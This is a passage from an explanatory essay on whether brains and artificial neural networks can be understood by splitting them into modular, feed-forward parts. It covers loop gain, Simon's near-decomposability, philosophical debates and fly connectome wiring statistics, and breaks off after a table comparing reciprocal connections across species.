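# Whether evolved neural systems can be understood by modular, feed-forward decomposition

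## What it means to understand a nervous system by its parts

A nervous system is the network of cells through which an animal senses its surroundings and controls its body. Neuroscientists often explain it as an engineer would explain a machine, by dividing it into parts, giving each part a job, and following the signal from the senses through one part after another to the muscles. Familiar maps of the human brain, which show one area for vision and another for speech, come from this approach. Doubts about it go back at least to Korbinian Brodmann, who mapped the cerebral cortex in the early twentieth century and thought that only very elementary functions could be located entirely in one place, as Béna and Goodman (2025) recount in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*.

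Brains have many connections that run backwards or sideways, and they evolved through changes to animals that already worked, with no designer to keep different functions separate. Researchers who study artificial neural networks have adopted the same method of explaining a system by its parts and have run into similar doubts.

### Units, weights and connections

A neuron is a cell that collects signals from other cells through contacts called synapses and sends out brief electrical pulses when enough signals arrive together. The units of an artificial neural network are much simplified neurons. Each unit multiplies every incoming number by a weight, which is the strength of that connection, adds up the products, and passes the total through a nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. The result is the unit's activity. Units that act at the same step form a layer,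 or stage. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) stress how much this simplification leaves out, including the rich mix of chemicals that real neurons exchange, the working subdivisions within each neuron, and the brain's many other types of cell.

One small network will do as an example. Picture an animal that turns towards light and speeds up when it smells food, with six units in three stages. The first stage holds a light unit and an odour unit, the middle stage holds two units, M1 and M2, and the last holds a steering unit and a speed unit. M1 adds the light signal and the odour signal. M2 takes the light signal and subtracts the odour signal. The steering unit averages M1 and M2, which gives back the light signal, and the speed unit takes half of M1 minus M2, which gives back the odour signal. With light at 3 and odour at 1, M1 stands at 4 and M2 at 2, so the animal steers with strength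 3 and swims at speed 1. (To keep the arithmetic easy, these units have no nonlinear step.)

All eight connections point from an earlier stage to a later one, so the network is feed-forward, meaning that signals pass from input to output without returning to a unit that has already acted. A connection from M1 to M2 would be lateral because it joins units of the same stage. A connection from the speed unit back to the odour unit would be a feedback connection and would create a loop, since the speed unit could then affect its own later input. A network with loops is recurrent. Lateral connections also create loops when they run both ways.

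Any recurrent network that finishes in a finite time can be redrawn without loops. *Going in circles is the way forward* (van Bergen and Kriegeskorte, 2020) illustrates this "unrolling" by adding lateral and feedback connections to a simple three-stage network, then drawing a fresh copy of the whole network for each time step. Unrolling the six-unit animal with feedback over three steps would give eighteen units, with every arrow pointing forward. This doesn't show that loops are unimportant, because, as van Bergen and Kriegeskorte note, an unrolled network may need more stages than an animal's brain has room for, whereas the real loop reuses the same few cells. The drawing is also a poor guide to the animal's parts, because it shows three odour units where the animal has one, and killing that one cell would remove all three.

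### Structural and functional modules

The word "module" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. A structural module is a group of units more densely connected to each other than to the rest of the network. A functional module is a part that does one job and that an experimenter can remove or change without disturbing what the other parts do.

The usual measure of structure, Q, compares the connections that fall inside groups with the number that chance would put there if somebody rewired the network at random, leaving each unit as many connections as before. Amer and Maul (2019), in *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks*, give it as

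Q = (1/2m) Σᵢⱼ (Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2m) δ(gᵢ, gⱼ)

where m is the number of connections, Aᵢⱼ is 1 if units i and j connect and 0 otherwise, kᵢ is the number of connections that unit i has, and δ is 1 when the two units belong to the same group and 0 when they don't. The six-unit animal scores no better than zero however one divides it, because each middle unit connects to every unit in the other two stages.

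If the animal had a second copy of the whole network, with no connections between the copies, and its muscles averaged their outputs, Q would rise to 0.5, the maximum for two groups. But silencing one copy would halve both steering and speed, so the copies would be structural modules but not functional ones.

Networks that learn can also be modular in structure while their modules specialise only weakly. Béna and Goodman built pairs of recurrent modules with 25 units each, showed each module one handwritten digit, and trained the pair to report one of the two digits. Which digit to report depended only on whether the two had the same parity. The task needed very little cooperation, since in principle each module could recognise its own digit and send the other a single bit. Béna and Goodman then varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the modules that exist, which in this design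 fixes Q at (1 − p) / 2(1 + p). Q passes 0.4, a level that researchers regard as very modular, once fewer than about one in nine of these connections remain. Even there, the modules specialised only weakly on all three measures. Specialisation rose sharply only when the modules were almost completely separate.

These are toy networks, and Béna and Goodman acknowledge that Q may not be the best measure of structure. Their finding that a part's job can change within a single trial is harder to dismiss. In some runs the two digits appeared at different times, and while only one was visible, the module that had not yet received its digit began to specialise on the visible one as well.

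### Ablation and subspaces

Researchers look for functional modules by removing or silencing a part and seeing what changes. They call this ablation, or a lesion when the part belongs to a brain. In the six-unit animal, with light at 3 and odour at 1, silencing M1 reduces steering from 3 to 1 and speed from 1 to −1, so the animal turns too weakly and swims backwards. Silencing M2 instead reduces steering to 2 and doubles speed. Each middle unit therefore affects both steering and speed. Neurons that respond to combinations of variables in this way show mixed selectivity, which would seem to suggest that the middle stage has no functional modules.

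If the activity of the two middle-stage neurons, M1 and M2, is plotted on the two axes of a graph, the state of that stage is a single point. A change in the light moves the point along the diagonal where M1 and M2 rise together, and a change in the odour moves it along the diagonal where one rises as the other falls. Each diagonal is a subspace, which means a set of directions in the joint activity of many units. A subspace can carry information that no single unit carries alone. The same idea applies to a thousand neurons, with a graph of a thousand axes.

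An experimenter can ablate a subspace as well as a unit. Subtracting the average of M1 and M2, which is 3, from both leaves them at 1 and −1, so steering falls to 0 and speed stays at 1. Setting both units to their average instead keeps steering at 3 but reduces speed to 0. Each removal impairs one function and spares the other (a double dissociation), so the animal has functional modules even though it has no structural ones.

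Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, turn this into a graded test. They look first for separate sets of units that each support one job, then for a rotation of the axes that separates the jobs, then for a looser transformation that may also stretch and slant the axes within a limit. The six-unit animal fails the test on individual units but passes with a 45-degree rotation. Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool (2026), in *The geometry of cognition*, a review of recordings from neural populations, stress that signals in real brains can likewise be separable in the joint activity even though the neurons form no separate classes. Ablating a subspace is simple arithmetic in a computer but far harder in a living brain, where there are tight limits on what an experimenter can observe or alter.

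### Three separate claims

People who explain a nervous system by following a signal through its parts usually rely on three claims at once:

- An explanation can ignore the loops. The forward path from input to output does the real work.
- Researchers can study the parts one at a time. What they learn by isolating or removing each part adds up to the truth about the whole.
- The parts match functions that people have names for, such as vision, memory or planning.

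A nervous system can be studied one part at a time even if its parts don't have functions we can easily name. The six-unit animal has no loops, and a researcher can study its parts separately, since M1 adds light and odour in the animal and would do the same in a dish. But there is no name for "light plus odour", and the middle stage doesn't have one cell for vision and another for smell.

Suppose instead that light and odour have separate paths, and that feedback inside the odour path keeps it active for a few seconds after the smell has gone. A feed-forward account would wrongly predict that the animal slows down as soon as the smell disappears. But a researcher can still study the odour path by itself, and can reasonably describe the feedback loop as providing short-term memory.

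Studying parts one at a time can also fail in systems without loops. If an animal has two light cells, and either alone can turn it as sharply as it can turn, removing one cell has no effect, but removing both eliminates steering. Someone who tested the cells one at a time would report that neither has anything to do with steering, even though their function is easy to name. Most real systems will fall somewhere between full independence and this kind of redundancy. Herbert Simon's term near-decomposability covers systems whose parts interact weakly enough to be studied almost separately.

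The claim about names is complicated by the fact that a name can describe either what a part responds to or what it brings about. In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) trained simple feed-forward networks and grouped the units in each layer, either by how they responded to inputs or by how they affected the output. The groupings based on inputs were mostly similar to each other, as were those based on outputs, but there was little agreement between the two kinds. A network's "vision cells" and "steering cells" may therefore be different sets that partly overlap.

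A nervous system may not have one correct set of parts. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that a network can have several legitimate decompositions, each judged by how well it supports prediction and intervention. In the six-unit animal, we need M1 and M2 to predict what a dying cell will do, but the diagonals are better for predicting what the animal will do without its sense of smell.

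### Fodor's modules

The best-known strong version of the modular view is in the philosopher Jerry Fodor's *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), which lists nine features of a module, including speed, automatic operation, a restricted subject matter and a fixed place in the brain. The most important is encapsulation, which means that a module can use its inputs and the information it stores, but nothing else the person knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) gives the standard illustration, two equal lines that look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. The lines still look unequal after a person measures them, because the visual module can't use the knowledge that they are equal.

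Fodor thought that perception and language worked like this but that reasoning and planning did not, since almost anything a person knows may bear on what to believe. He took this as bad news for cognitive science because he thought successful science needs subsystems that behave in isolation roughly as they do within the whole system. He thus treated the one-part-at-a-time claim as a precondition for successful science. Fodor's modules also have names, such as face recognition. His view is less strict about loops, since encapsulation rules out feedback from a person's beliefs into a module but allows loops inside it.

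Critics dispute even the half of Fodor's claim about perception. When people watch lips say "ga" while a recording plays "ba", they report hearing "da", so vision affects the hearing of speech. A defender can reply that speech perception is a single module with two kinds of input. That reply is less convincing for another illusion, in which one flash accompanied by two beeps looks like two flashes, because there is no plausible single system for flashes and beeps. Later writers, especially Peter Carruthers, have applied the word "module" to the whole mind, including reasoning, but to do so they drop most of Fodor's list of features, including encapsulation in his sense. Their modules are close to functional modules as defined above.

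### Predicting what happens after a change

Researchers disagree about what it means to understand a brain, but He et al. name prediction, control and simplicity as the common themes. In the rest of this report, an explanation succeeds to the extent that it predicts what happens when someone changes a part or presents new input.

Predicting normal behaviour is much easier. Suppose the six-unit animal lives where bright places always smell of food, so that the odour signal is always a third of the light signal. A naturalist who decides that light alone drives both steering and speed will predict every movement correctly. If someone then lights a lamp in clean water, the naturalist will expect the animal to swim towards it, but the animal will turn to face the lamp and stay where it is. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) argues that such cases matter in practice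 because people observe only a small sample of what a system does, so a good explanation should carry over to new versions of a task. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) traces the demand about changed parts to the philosopher James Woodward, who argued that explanations should cover behaviour after interventions as well as ordinary inputs and outputs.

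Several weaker findings can pass for an explanation of this kind. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point out that a part may contain information that the rest of the system never uses. For example, a car's speedometer shows the speed but does nothing to move the car (adapted from an example that Béna and Goodman credit to Ralph Adolphs and David Anderson). Researchers may also know that a part matters to a behaviour without knowing what it does. Silencing M1 proves that it matters to steering, but predicting a steering strength of 1 and a speed of −1 would have required knowing that M1 adds light and odour. Hu and colleagues want explanations to yield such predictions, both about what should change and about what should stay the same.

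Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the methods of neuroscience to a processor from early home computers and game consoles that engineers already understand completely. They had the full wiring diagram of its 3,510 transistors and a simulator that ran three video games on it. Removing a single transistor had no effect in 1,565 cases and stopped every game in 1,560. Removing some of the others stopped only one game, such as Donkey Kong, because that game happened to depend on the small jobs they do, such as parts of an addition. It would be a mistake to conclude that any of these transistors is specific to Donkey Kong. The list of removals accurately records the effects on these three games but would be little help with a fourth.

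The simulator is an awkward case for the standard because it predicts the effect of any removal but explains nothing. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) raises the same difficulty about language models, the programs that learn to predict text. One could write out such a model in full as a single enormous formula, but the formula would be useless as an explanation. So the prediction has to come from a description of the parts and their jobs that is short enough for a person to reason with. Engineers have such a description for the processor. Instructions arrive from memory, a decoder switches on the circuits they call for, an arithmetic unit does the sums, and registers hold the results. From this description, an engineer can work out how a broken adder will affect a program that nobody has run yet.

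## When a system with feedback can be split into parts

An engineer can describe a processor by its decoder, adder and registers because each does much the same thing whatever the others are doing. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) asked how common such systems are in nature. He argued that most complex systems consist of parts within parts, that evolution tends to produce systems with this structure, and that the structure also lets people understand them.

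### Fast within parts, slow between them

Simon's main example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms are good but imperfect insulators, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles in each room settle within hours at roughly the average of their starting temperatures. The rooms take days to even out, and during that time one thermometer per room is enough to track temperatures throughout the building.

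A table of the rates at which heat flows between each pair of cubicles makes this exact. If cubicles from the same room are listed side by side, the large numbers form square blocks along the diagonal, and every number outside the blocks is smaller than some small value ε. A system with such a table is nearly decomposable, and fewer systems qualify if ε has to be smaller. Each part of a nearly decomposable system behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends on them only in aggregate, here through their average temperature.

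Feedback does not prevent a system from being split into parts. Heat flows both ways through every inner wall of the building, creating many loops, but a physicist can still study one room by itself for an hour or two. Over longer periods, weak links matter. If one of two equal rooms first settles at 30 degrees and the other at 10, both will eventually reach 20, so a prediction based only on the warm room would be wrong by ten degrees. Watson and Pollack, in *Modular Interdependency in Complex Dynamical Systems*, warn against treating modules as if they barely affected each other. They add that even a few connections can have large effects, because one part may respond sharply to small changes in another. A structural module may therefore still depend heavily on the rest of its network.

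Brains may fail Simon's conditions in two ways. First, Simon himself noted that nerve cells, like telephone wires, allow strong and specific interactions over long distances, so neighbouring cells need not belong to the same block. Second, the aggregate may leave out information that matters. In the six-unit animal, the average of M1 and M2 carries the light signal, but the difference between them carries the odour signal, so a description that kept only the average would lose the odour signal.

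### The watchmakers

Simon used a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, to explain why evolution should favour such systems. Their watches have 1,000 parts each, and whenever the phone rings, the watchmaker has to put down the unfinished piece, which falls apart. Tempus builds each watch in one go, so he loses all his work on it. Hora builds stable sub-assemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger one, and then joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. He has to complete 111 assemblies per watch, but when he is interrupted he loses only his work on the current one.

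Suppose the chance p of an interruption while a watchmaker adds a part is 0.01. The chance of adding n parts in a row without interruption is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 0.9 for Hora's ten parts and about 0.00004 for Tempus's thousand. Simon estimated that Tempus would take about four thousand times as long as Hora to make a watch.

That figure is about twice the correct value. Simon counted five parts for each of Hora's attempts, which is roughly what an interrupted attempt wastes, but nine attempts in ten succeed and use all ten parts. The expected number of steps to add n parts in a row is ((1 − p)⁻ⁿ − 1)/p. This gives about 2.3 million steps per watch for Tempus. Hora needs 10.6 steps per assembly, or about 1,170 per watch, so the true ratio is close to 2,000. Simon didn't intend the number literally, and Hora's advantage is enormous either way.

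The story's relevance to evolution is less clear. Watson and Pollack point out that neither watchmaker has to search for a design, because both already know how the parts fit together. Simon's second example does involve search. A thief blindly trying combinations on a safe with ten dials of a hundred settings each will need about fifty billion billion attempts on average, but only about 500 if the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting. However, these dials are completely independent, whereas the parts of a nearly decomposable system still affect each other.

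Evolution also differs from watchmaking because an unfinished watch doesn't have to work, whereas every ancestor of a living animal had to feed, escape and breed with the nervous system it had. Simon suggested that many ancestors of an organism's genetic program were themselves viable, as programs for the sub-assemblies. That is plausible for cells, which lived alone before they formed bodies, but much less plausible for brain regions, since no visual cortex ever lived by itself. And if a mutation adds a strong connection between two working circuits and the animal does better with it, the watchmaker argument gives no reason for selection to remove it.

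Forty years later, *Near decomposability and the speed of evolution* (Simon, 2002) recast the argument in terms of mutation and selection, claiming that nearly decomposable organisms gain fitness faster than others. The usual reason for expecting this is that a change to one part will do little damage elsewhere. This version does apply to changes in working animals, and researchers can test it by simulating evolution. But it predicts only a tendency, so the strength of the links in any particular brain still has to be measured.

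Simon also saw that his theory might seem more successful than it is. If some important systems are complex but not hierarchic, people may fail to notice or understand them, and the systems they do understand will all look decomposable. He did not say how much of the theory's apparent success this explains.

### A loop of two parts

A small example shows how much depends on the strength of a loop. Suppose part A and part B each add their own outside input to a signal from the other:

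x_A = I_A + b·x_B

x_B = I_B + a·x_A

Here x is a part's activity, I is its outside input, a is the strength of the connection from A to B, and b is the strength of the connection back. Putting the second equation into the first gives

x_A = (I_A + b·I_B) / (1 − ab)

The product ab is the loop gain, the factor by which one trip around the loop multiplies a signal. In this example it lies between 0 and 1. At a gain of 1 or more, a steady input would make the activity grow without limit.

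Suppose A receives an input of 1 and B receives none. The last column of the table shows what a researcher who overestimated a by 5 per cent would predict for the intact loop.

| Loop gain | A's response | A's response without B | Prediction with a 5% too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1 | 1.01 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 2.11 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 | 18.2 |

At a gain of 0.01, a researcher can ignore B and be wrong by only 1 per cent. At 0.9, removing B reduces A's response from 10 to 1. B has no input of its own and would be silent without A, however, so nine-tenths of A's activity can't be credited to B alone. The response is 10 because the signal keeps going round, contributing 1, then 0.9, then 0.81 and so on, and every trip uses both connections. If the connection from A to B were half as strong and the one back twice as strong, A would respond exactly as before. The amplification depends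 on the product of the two strengths, so there is no correct way to divide it between the parts.

Wimsatt (2006), in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, describes a similar case from electronics. A coil, a capacitor and a resistor oscillate when connected in a closed circuit with a voltage source, although none of them oscillates alone. Engineers can still calculate the frequency from the properties of the components. Likewise, a researcher could measure a and b in separate dishes and correctly predict a response of 10. Studying parts in isolation can therefore work even in a strong loop, provided the researcher also knows how they connect. But the researcher would be wrong to treat the effect of removing a part as that part's own contribution.

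Predicting the whole from its parts becomes harder as the gain rises. At a gain of 0.9, the 5 per cent error in a produces an 82 per cent error in the prediction. Overestimating a by 12 per cent would push the calculated gain past 1, and the researcher would expect runaway activity in a loop that is actually stable.

Strong loops can make a system look misleadingly like Simon's building, where slow changes shared by several rooms are a sign of weak links. At a gain of 0.9, each trip around the loop removes only a tenth of the remaining deviation after a disturbance, so A and B recover slowly together even though the links between them are strong.

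### When feedback changes what a part does

A and B follow simple rules that make their combined behaviour easy to calculate. Neurons respond less evenly, and in *Cognition, Concurrency Theory and Reverberations in the Brain*, Bowman and Su ask whether a neural component keeps its behaviour when connected to others. Software engineers depend on their components keeping their behaviour. For example, a procedure for sending messages works the same way in any larger program.

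Bowman and Su simulated two units, Z and X, that inhibit each other. Both receive the same excitation from outside, but X receives slightly more outside inhibition. Soon after the input begins, Z becomes highly active and X stays low, so the pair works as a "winner-take-all" circuit, which could choose between a left-hand and a right-hand response. When Bowman and Su passed the output on to two further units, the original pair behaved as before. But when they replaced the steady outside inhibition with feedback, so that each further unit inhibited the unit that excited it, neither Z nor X clearly won.

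They next left all the connections in place but made the further units much harder to excite, and the winner-take-all behaviour returned. Those units were almost silent, so very little signal came back round the loop, and the loop gain was close to zero even though the wiring was the same. Gain also changes from moment to moment in networks of this kind, because a unit near its minimum or maximum activity barely responds to a change in its input. A brain circuit could therefore be nearly decomposable in some states but not in others.

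Bowman and Su conclude that neural models, especially recurrent ones, are "structurally flat". Adding a component may mean readjusting every parameter. They think this helps explain why modellers have produced many small, specialised networks but few models of the whole mind. They acknowledge that they designed their example to make the point starkly, and they leave open whether real brains have some arrangement that shields components from each other.

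The result counts most against the claim that parts match functions with familiar names. Z and X followed the same equations throughout, and anyone who knew those equations could have calculated the feedback's effect. "Winner-take-all" was a fair description of the pair under steady input, but not after the input began to depend on the pair's own activity.

### Unrolling the loop

Unrolling, the redrawing of a recurrent network without its loops, works for the two-part loop as well. If A₁ and B₁ are the activities at step 1, the next copies are

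A₂ = I_A + b·B₁

B₂ = I_B + a·A₁

and so on. Running the loop for T steps gives exactly the same result as sending a signal once through T stages, as long as every stage has the same weights and receives the same outside input as the loop does at that step. Bowman and Su's units need one more kind of connection, from each unit to its own next copy, because they carry over 60 per cent of their activity from one step to the next.

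The feed-forward view is partly right. Effects never come before their causes, so a researcher with a complete record of a network's activity can trace a signal forward through it, even if the network has loops. The trace needs only a few stages if the behaviour ends before much of the signal has returned, or if the loop is weak. For example, with a loop gain of 0.01 and both parts starting from zero, part A is within 1 per cent of its final value after one step.

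With a gain of 0.9, it takes 87 steps to get that close, so the unrolled network needs 174 units to approximate what two units do in the loop. The network's length also limits how long a memory it can explain. A loop with a gain of exactly 1 can keep a brief input circulating indefinitely, which would make it a simple memory, but an unrolled copy stops at its last stage. Working out what the animal remembers a minute later therefore requires a longer network.

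Unrolling also hides the reason for the behaviour. The formula 1/(1 − ab) explains it far better than a list of 87 stages, because the formula is short and immediately shows the effect of weakening either connection.

### Splitting as a research strategy

Biologists can rarely measure loop gain before they start, so they guess at the parts and see how much the guess explains. Bechtel and Richardson (1993), in *Discovering Complexity*, divide this strategy into decomposition (separating a system into components) and localisation (assigning particular functions to particular structures). They regard both as useful rules of thumb that can fail, because nature is not always decomposable.

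Bechtel (1997) uses language as an example in *Dynamics and Decomposition*. In 1861 Paul Broca attributed articulate speech to a single area at the front of the brain. In 1874 Carl Wernicke distinguished several language tasks and placed them in different areas. Explanations at this stage usually assume that signals run in one direction. When researchers later find feedback, they arrive at what Bechtel calls an integrated system, in which each part adjusts the activity of others but is independent enough that researchers can still say what it does. On this view, a crude first guess is valuable because researchers can learn from its failures how to improve it.

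That defence is sensible, but it makes the strategy hard to refute, because a researcher can always answer a failed prediction by adding another part or feedback connection. The parts are worth keeping only if the revised account predicts something new, such as the effect of cutting the added connection.

Wimsatt offers a way to check how much a property depends on organisation. He lists four conditions that it must meet to be a mere sum of the parts:

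- Rearranging the parts, or exchanging them for equivalent ones, leaves the property as it was.
- Adding or removing parts changes only its amount.
- Taking the system apart and regrouping the pieces makes no difference.
- The parts neither reinforce nor inhibit each other in producing it.

Mass passes all four tests. So does the total amplification of an idealised chain of amplifiers, since amplifiers that multiply a signal by 2, 3 and 4 multiply it by 24 in any order. Real amplifiers distort signals that are too weak or too strong, so their order does matter. The response of the two-part loop fails because A and B reinforce each other. Wimsatt warns that scientists tend to try different ways of dividing a system until a property looks like a simple sum, and then forget that it does so only under special conditions.

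He builds on a distinction by the biologist Richard Levins. In an aggregate system, the whole is a statistic of the parts, such as a total or an average. In a composed system, such as an engineer's circuit, the arrangement also matters, but tests on isolated parts can establish all of their properties. In an evolved system, the parts have changed together for so long that it may be unclear what the parts are. The two-part loop is a composed system at any gain, so feedback alone doesn't make a brain an evolved system in Levins's sense. A brain would be one if its parts changed how other parts respond, or if there were no good way to draw boundaries between them.

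### The case against splitting brains

Schierwagen (2018), in *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences*, argues that brains are evolved systems in Levins's sense and that researchers should stop treating them as nearly decomposable. He writes the assumption he rejects as

P(S) = P₁(S₁) ∧ P₂(S₂) ∧ … ∧ Pₘ(Sₘ)

where ∧ means "and". In words, the whole system S has an ability P because each part has one of the smaller abilities that make it up, and the interactions between parts add nothing of importance.

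Some of Schierwagen's evidence concerns the "column", a small block of cortex that many neuroscientists took to be a standard unit repeated across the brain. Large modelling projects relied on this idea. But researchers found that the makeup of columns varies between species, and they could not identify a basic computation that columns perform. He also notes that one function may involve many separate structures and that one structure may serve several functions. These are good reasons to doubt that brain areas match neatly with named abilities. They don't rule out every other way of dividing the brain, since even the six-unit animal has separable functions that no single middle unit carries.

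He also argues that nobody can infer a system's internal organisation from its behaviour, because many organisations produce the same behaviour. This is true of the two-part loop if experimenters record only from A, whose response is 10 both when a = 0.9 and b = 1 and when a = 3 and b = 0.3. Recording from B would distinguish the two cases, because B's activity is 9 in the first and 30 in the second. The problem is serious when experimenters can record from only a few parts of a system, and it shrinks as they record from more.

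Schierwagen's most sweeping argument comes from the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who held that some systems depend on loops that any division destroys, so studying the pieces can't recover the whole. Schierwagen concludes that attempts to understand the brain by taking it apart "must necessarily fail". This would follow if the brain were such a system, but Schierwagen largely assumes that it is because its interactions are strong and nonlinear. Nonlinearity is a poor test of whether a system can be split into parts. The two-part loop is linear, meaning that doubling all its inputs doubles its outputs, yet at a gain of 0.9 removing a part gives a badly misleading picture. Highly nonlinear parts with very weak links may be easy to study one at a time. How strongly the parts of a brain interact has to be measured by experiment, and may differ from one circuit to another.

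### Describing the whole by its dynamics

Some researchers prefer to describe how the whole system changes over time. The state of the two-part loop can be plotted as a point, with A's activity on one axis and B's on the other. With a = 0.9, b = 1 and an input of 1 to A, every starting point leads to the state where A is at 10 and B is at 9. A state that nearby states lead to is called an attractor. Two units that inhibit each other strongly enough can have two attractors, one with the first unit more active and one with the second, and a brief input may then switch them permanently from one to the other. Researchers have analysed small evolved robot controllers in this way.

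The philosopher Timothy van Gelder used James Watt's steam engine governor to argue that minds may need this kind of explanation. The engine's flywheel spins a spindle with hinged arms. As the wheel speeds up, the arms swing outwards and begin to close the steam valve, which slows the wheel. A computer could do the same job by measuring the speed, comparing it with a target and calculating a correction. The governor has no such steps. Its arms and wheel continuously affect each other, and van Gelder took this to mean that it doesn't divide into components with separate tasks.

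Bechtel replies that the steam engine's governor plainly does have parts. The valve controls the steam, the arms respond to speed, and a linkage connects the two. These parts don't match the steps someone would list when working out how to regulate an engine. If brains are similar, researchers should expect to find working parts whose jobs have no everyday names.

Bechtel also thinks that an explanation can combine dynamics with division into parts. He cites Terrence Deacon's proposal that the brain areas involved in a given aspect of language form densely recurrent groups. On this proposal, each group settles into an attractor and then passes its result on more slowly to areas closer to the control of speech. If Deacon is right, a researcher could explain each group by its dynamics and the interaction between groups by a roughly feed-forward account, much as Simon treated rooms and buildings.

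Silberstein and Chemero argue in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences* that systems neuroscience already contains explanations that use neither decomposition nor localisation. They conclude that philosophers must either broaden the idea of a mechanism to include these explanations or accept that some good explanations are not mechanistic.

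Explanations based on attractors can predict the effects of some changes. A researcher who knows only the attractors can predict whether a circuit will recover from a brief disturbance and roughly how long it will take. To predict the effect of damage, the researcher also needs to know which part of the circuit each term in the equations represents. For example, an equation for the speed of a steam engine might fit its normal running perfectly, but an engineer can't use it to predict what will happen when the linkage snaps without knowing which term represents the linkage.

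## What wiring diagrams show about loops and modules

A connectome maps the neurons and synapses of a nervous system. It shows which parts of a brain connect, but it can't show how strongly they interact. In 1986 biologists published a connectome of a millimetre-long worm with 302 neurons. Since 2023 they have published maps of whole fly brains, which are large enough for researchers to check whether signals run mainly one way and whether the wiring falls into modules.

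### How a connectome is made

Biologists preserve a brain, cut it into slices much thinner than a cell, and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. They follow each neuron from slice to slice. Most fly neurons have two kinds of branch: dendrites, which mainly receive signals, and an axon, which mainly sends them. Synapses are visible in the photographs, and the number of synapses from one neuron to another roughly measures how strongly the first can affect the second.

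The measure is rough because a photograph shows a contact but not the size of the signal that crosses it, or even for certain whether that signal excites or inhibits the receiving cell. Programs can predict from a synapse's appearance which chemical it releases, but the effect also depends on the receiving cell. *The connectome of an insect brain* (Winding, Pedigo and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from the adult fly. The neurons that encode smells for learning normally excite their partners, but they inhibit each other where their axons meet because the axon tips carry a different receptor.

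Synapse counts also leave out hormones and other chemicals that reach cells through the blood or the surrounding fluid. And since each map shows one animal at the moment it was killed, it can't show how connections change as an animal learns.

### Loops in the brain of a fly larva

Winding and colleagues mapped the brain of a six-hour-old fruit fly larva, which has about 548,000 synapses and 3,016 neurons, including those that bring signals into the brain. Larvae at this age can already learn, remember and choose between actions.

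A real brain has no labelled stages, so Winding and colleagues first had to decide which connections point forwards. They used a program that places every neuron between the senses and the outputs, in an order meant to minimise backward connections and long jumps. A connection towards the output end then counts as feed-forward, and one towards the sensory end counts as feedback. This method favours the feed-forward view because it looks for an order with little feedback. But every loop must contain at least one backward connection, so no order can remove all the feedback from a network with loops.

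Textbooks usually describe synapses that run from an axon to a dendrite. In the larva a third of the synapses are of other kinds:

| Connection | Share of synapses | Main direction |
|---|---|---|
| Axon to dendrite | 66.6% | Feed-forward |
| Axon to axon | 25.8% | Mixed, more feed-forward |
| Dendrite to dendrite | 5.8% | Mixed, more feed-forward |
| Dendrite to axon | 1.8% | Feedback |

A synapse onto an axon may change a neuron's output without changing its input. This can't happen in the simple units of an artificial network, because they add up all their inputs in one place.

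To find loops that pass through several cells, Winding and colleagues simulated signals spreading from one neuron at a time. Each synapse had a 5 per cent chance of passing the signal on, so a connection with twenty synapses passed it on almost two times in three. They followed each signal for up to five steps, the longest path that earlier experiments had shown to work in a larva. By this test, 41 per cent of the brain's neurons belong to at least one loop. The simulation used only axon-to-dendrite synapses and treated excitation and inhibition alike, so it could find loops but not show what they do.

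The loops are concentrated around the mushroom body, the part of an insect's brain where it learns which smells are good or bad. There, Kenyon cells encode the smell, output neurons signal its learned value, and dopamine neurons deliver the reward or punishment signal that changes this value. Other cells carry signals from the output neurons back to the dopamine neurons, so what the larva already expects may affect what it learns next. On average, 57 per cent of the neurons that a dopamine neuron can reach send a signal back to it. The figure is 45 per cent for the output neurons, but only 1.2 per cent for the neurons that carry sensory signals into the brain's interior.

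A feed-forward account therefore looks reasonable for the first steps of smell but poor for learning. Kenyon cells also score almost zero (0.1 per cent), but that figure is misleading because the simulation left out the axon-to-axon synapses through which they exchange signals with the dopamine neurons.

Even the neurons that carry commands out of the brain take part in feedback. Of those that run to the nerve cord, 37 per cent also connect to other brain neurons, so the brain may receive a copy of the commands it sends.

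The larva's neurons are also hard to assign to stages or senses. Every output neuron is within three steps of some sensory neuron, but most also receive signals from the same sense by longer routes. Only about one neuron in eight receives signals from a single sense. Winding and colleagues sorted the neurons into 93 cell types. Neurons of the same type have similar partners but may hardly connect to each other, so the types are not structural modules in the sense used here.

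### Short loops in the adult brain

The adult fly's brain has about forty times as many neurons. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Network statistics of the whole-brain connectome of Drosophila*, analysed 127,978 of them, joined by 2.6 million connections of at least five synapses each. They found that 93.3 per cent of the neurons belong to one group in which a signal could travel from any neuron to any other. In a strictly feed-forward network, the largest such group would be a single neuron.

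This result is weaker than it looks. Each neuron in this brain has about twenty incoming and twenty outgoing connections, and a randomly wired network with that many per neuron would also form one giant group. The typical route between two neurons takes four or five steps, and very little of a signal may reach the end.

Direct two-way connections are better evidence, because they are much more common than chance would make them. If one fly neuron connects to another, the second connects back 13.8 per cent of the time. Lin and colleagues compared this with random networks in which every neuron keeps its number of connections, and did the same for wiring diagrams from other animals:

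| Wiring diagram | Neurons | Connections that run both ways | Compared with random wiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, whole nervous system | 302 | 37.2% | 5.0 times |
| Adult fly, whole brain | 127,978 | 13.8% | 43.8 times |
| Zebrafish larva, part of the hindbrain | 419 | 11.3% | 2.6 times |
| Mouse, part of the visual cortex | 111 | 8.8% | 1.3 times |

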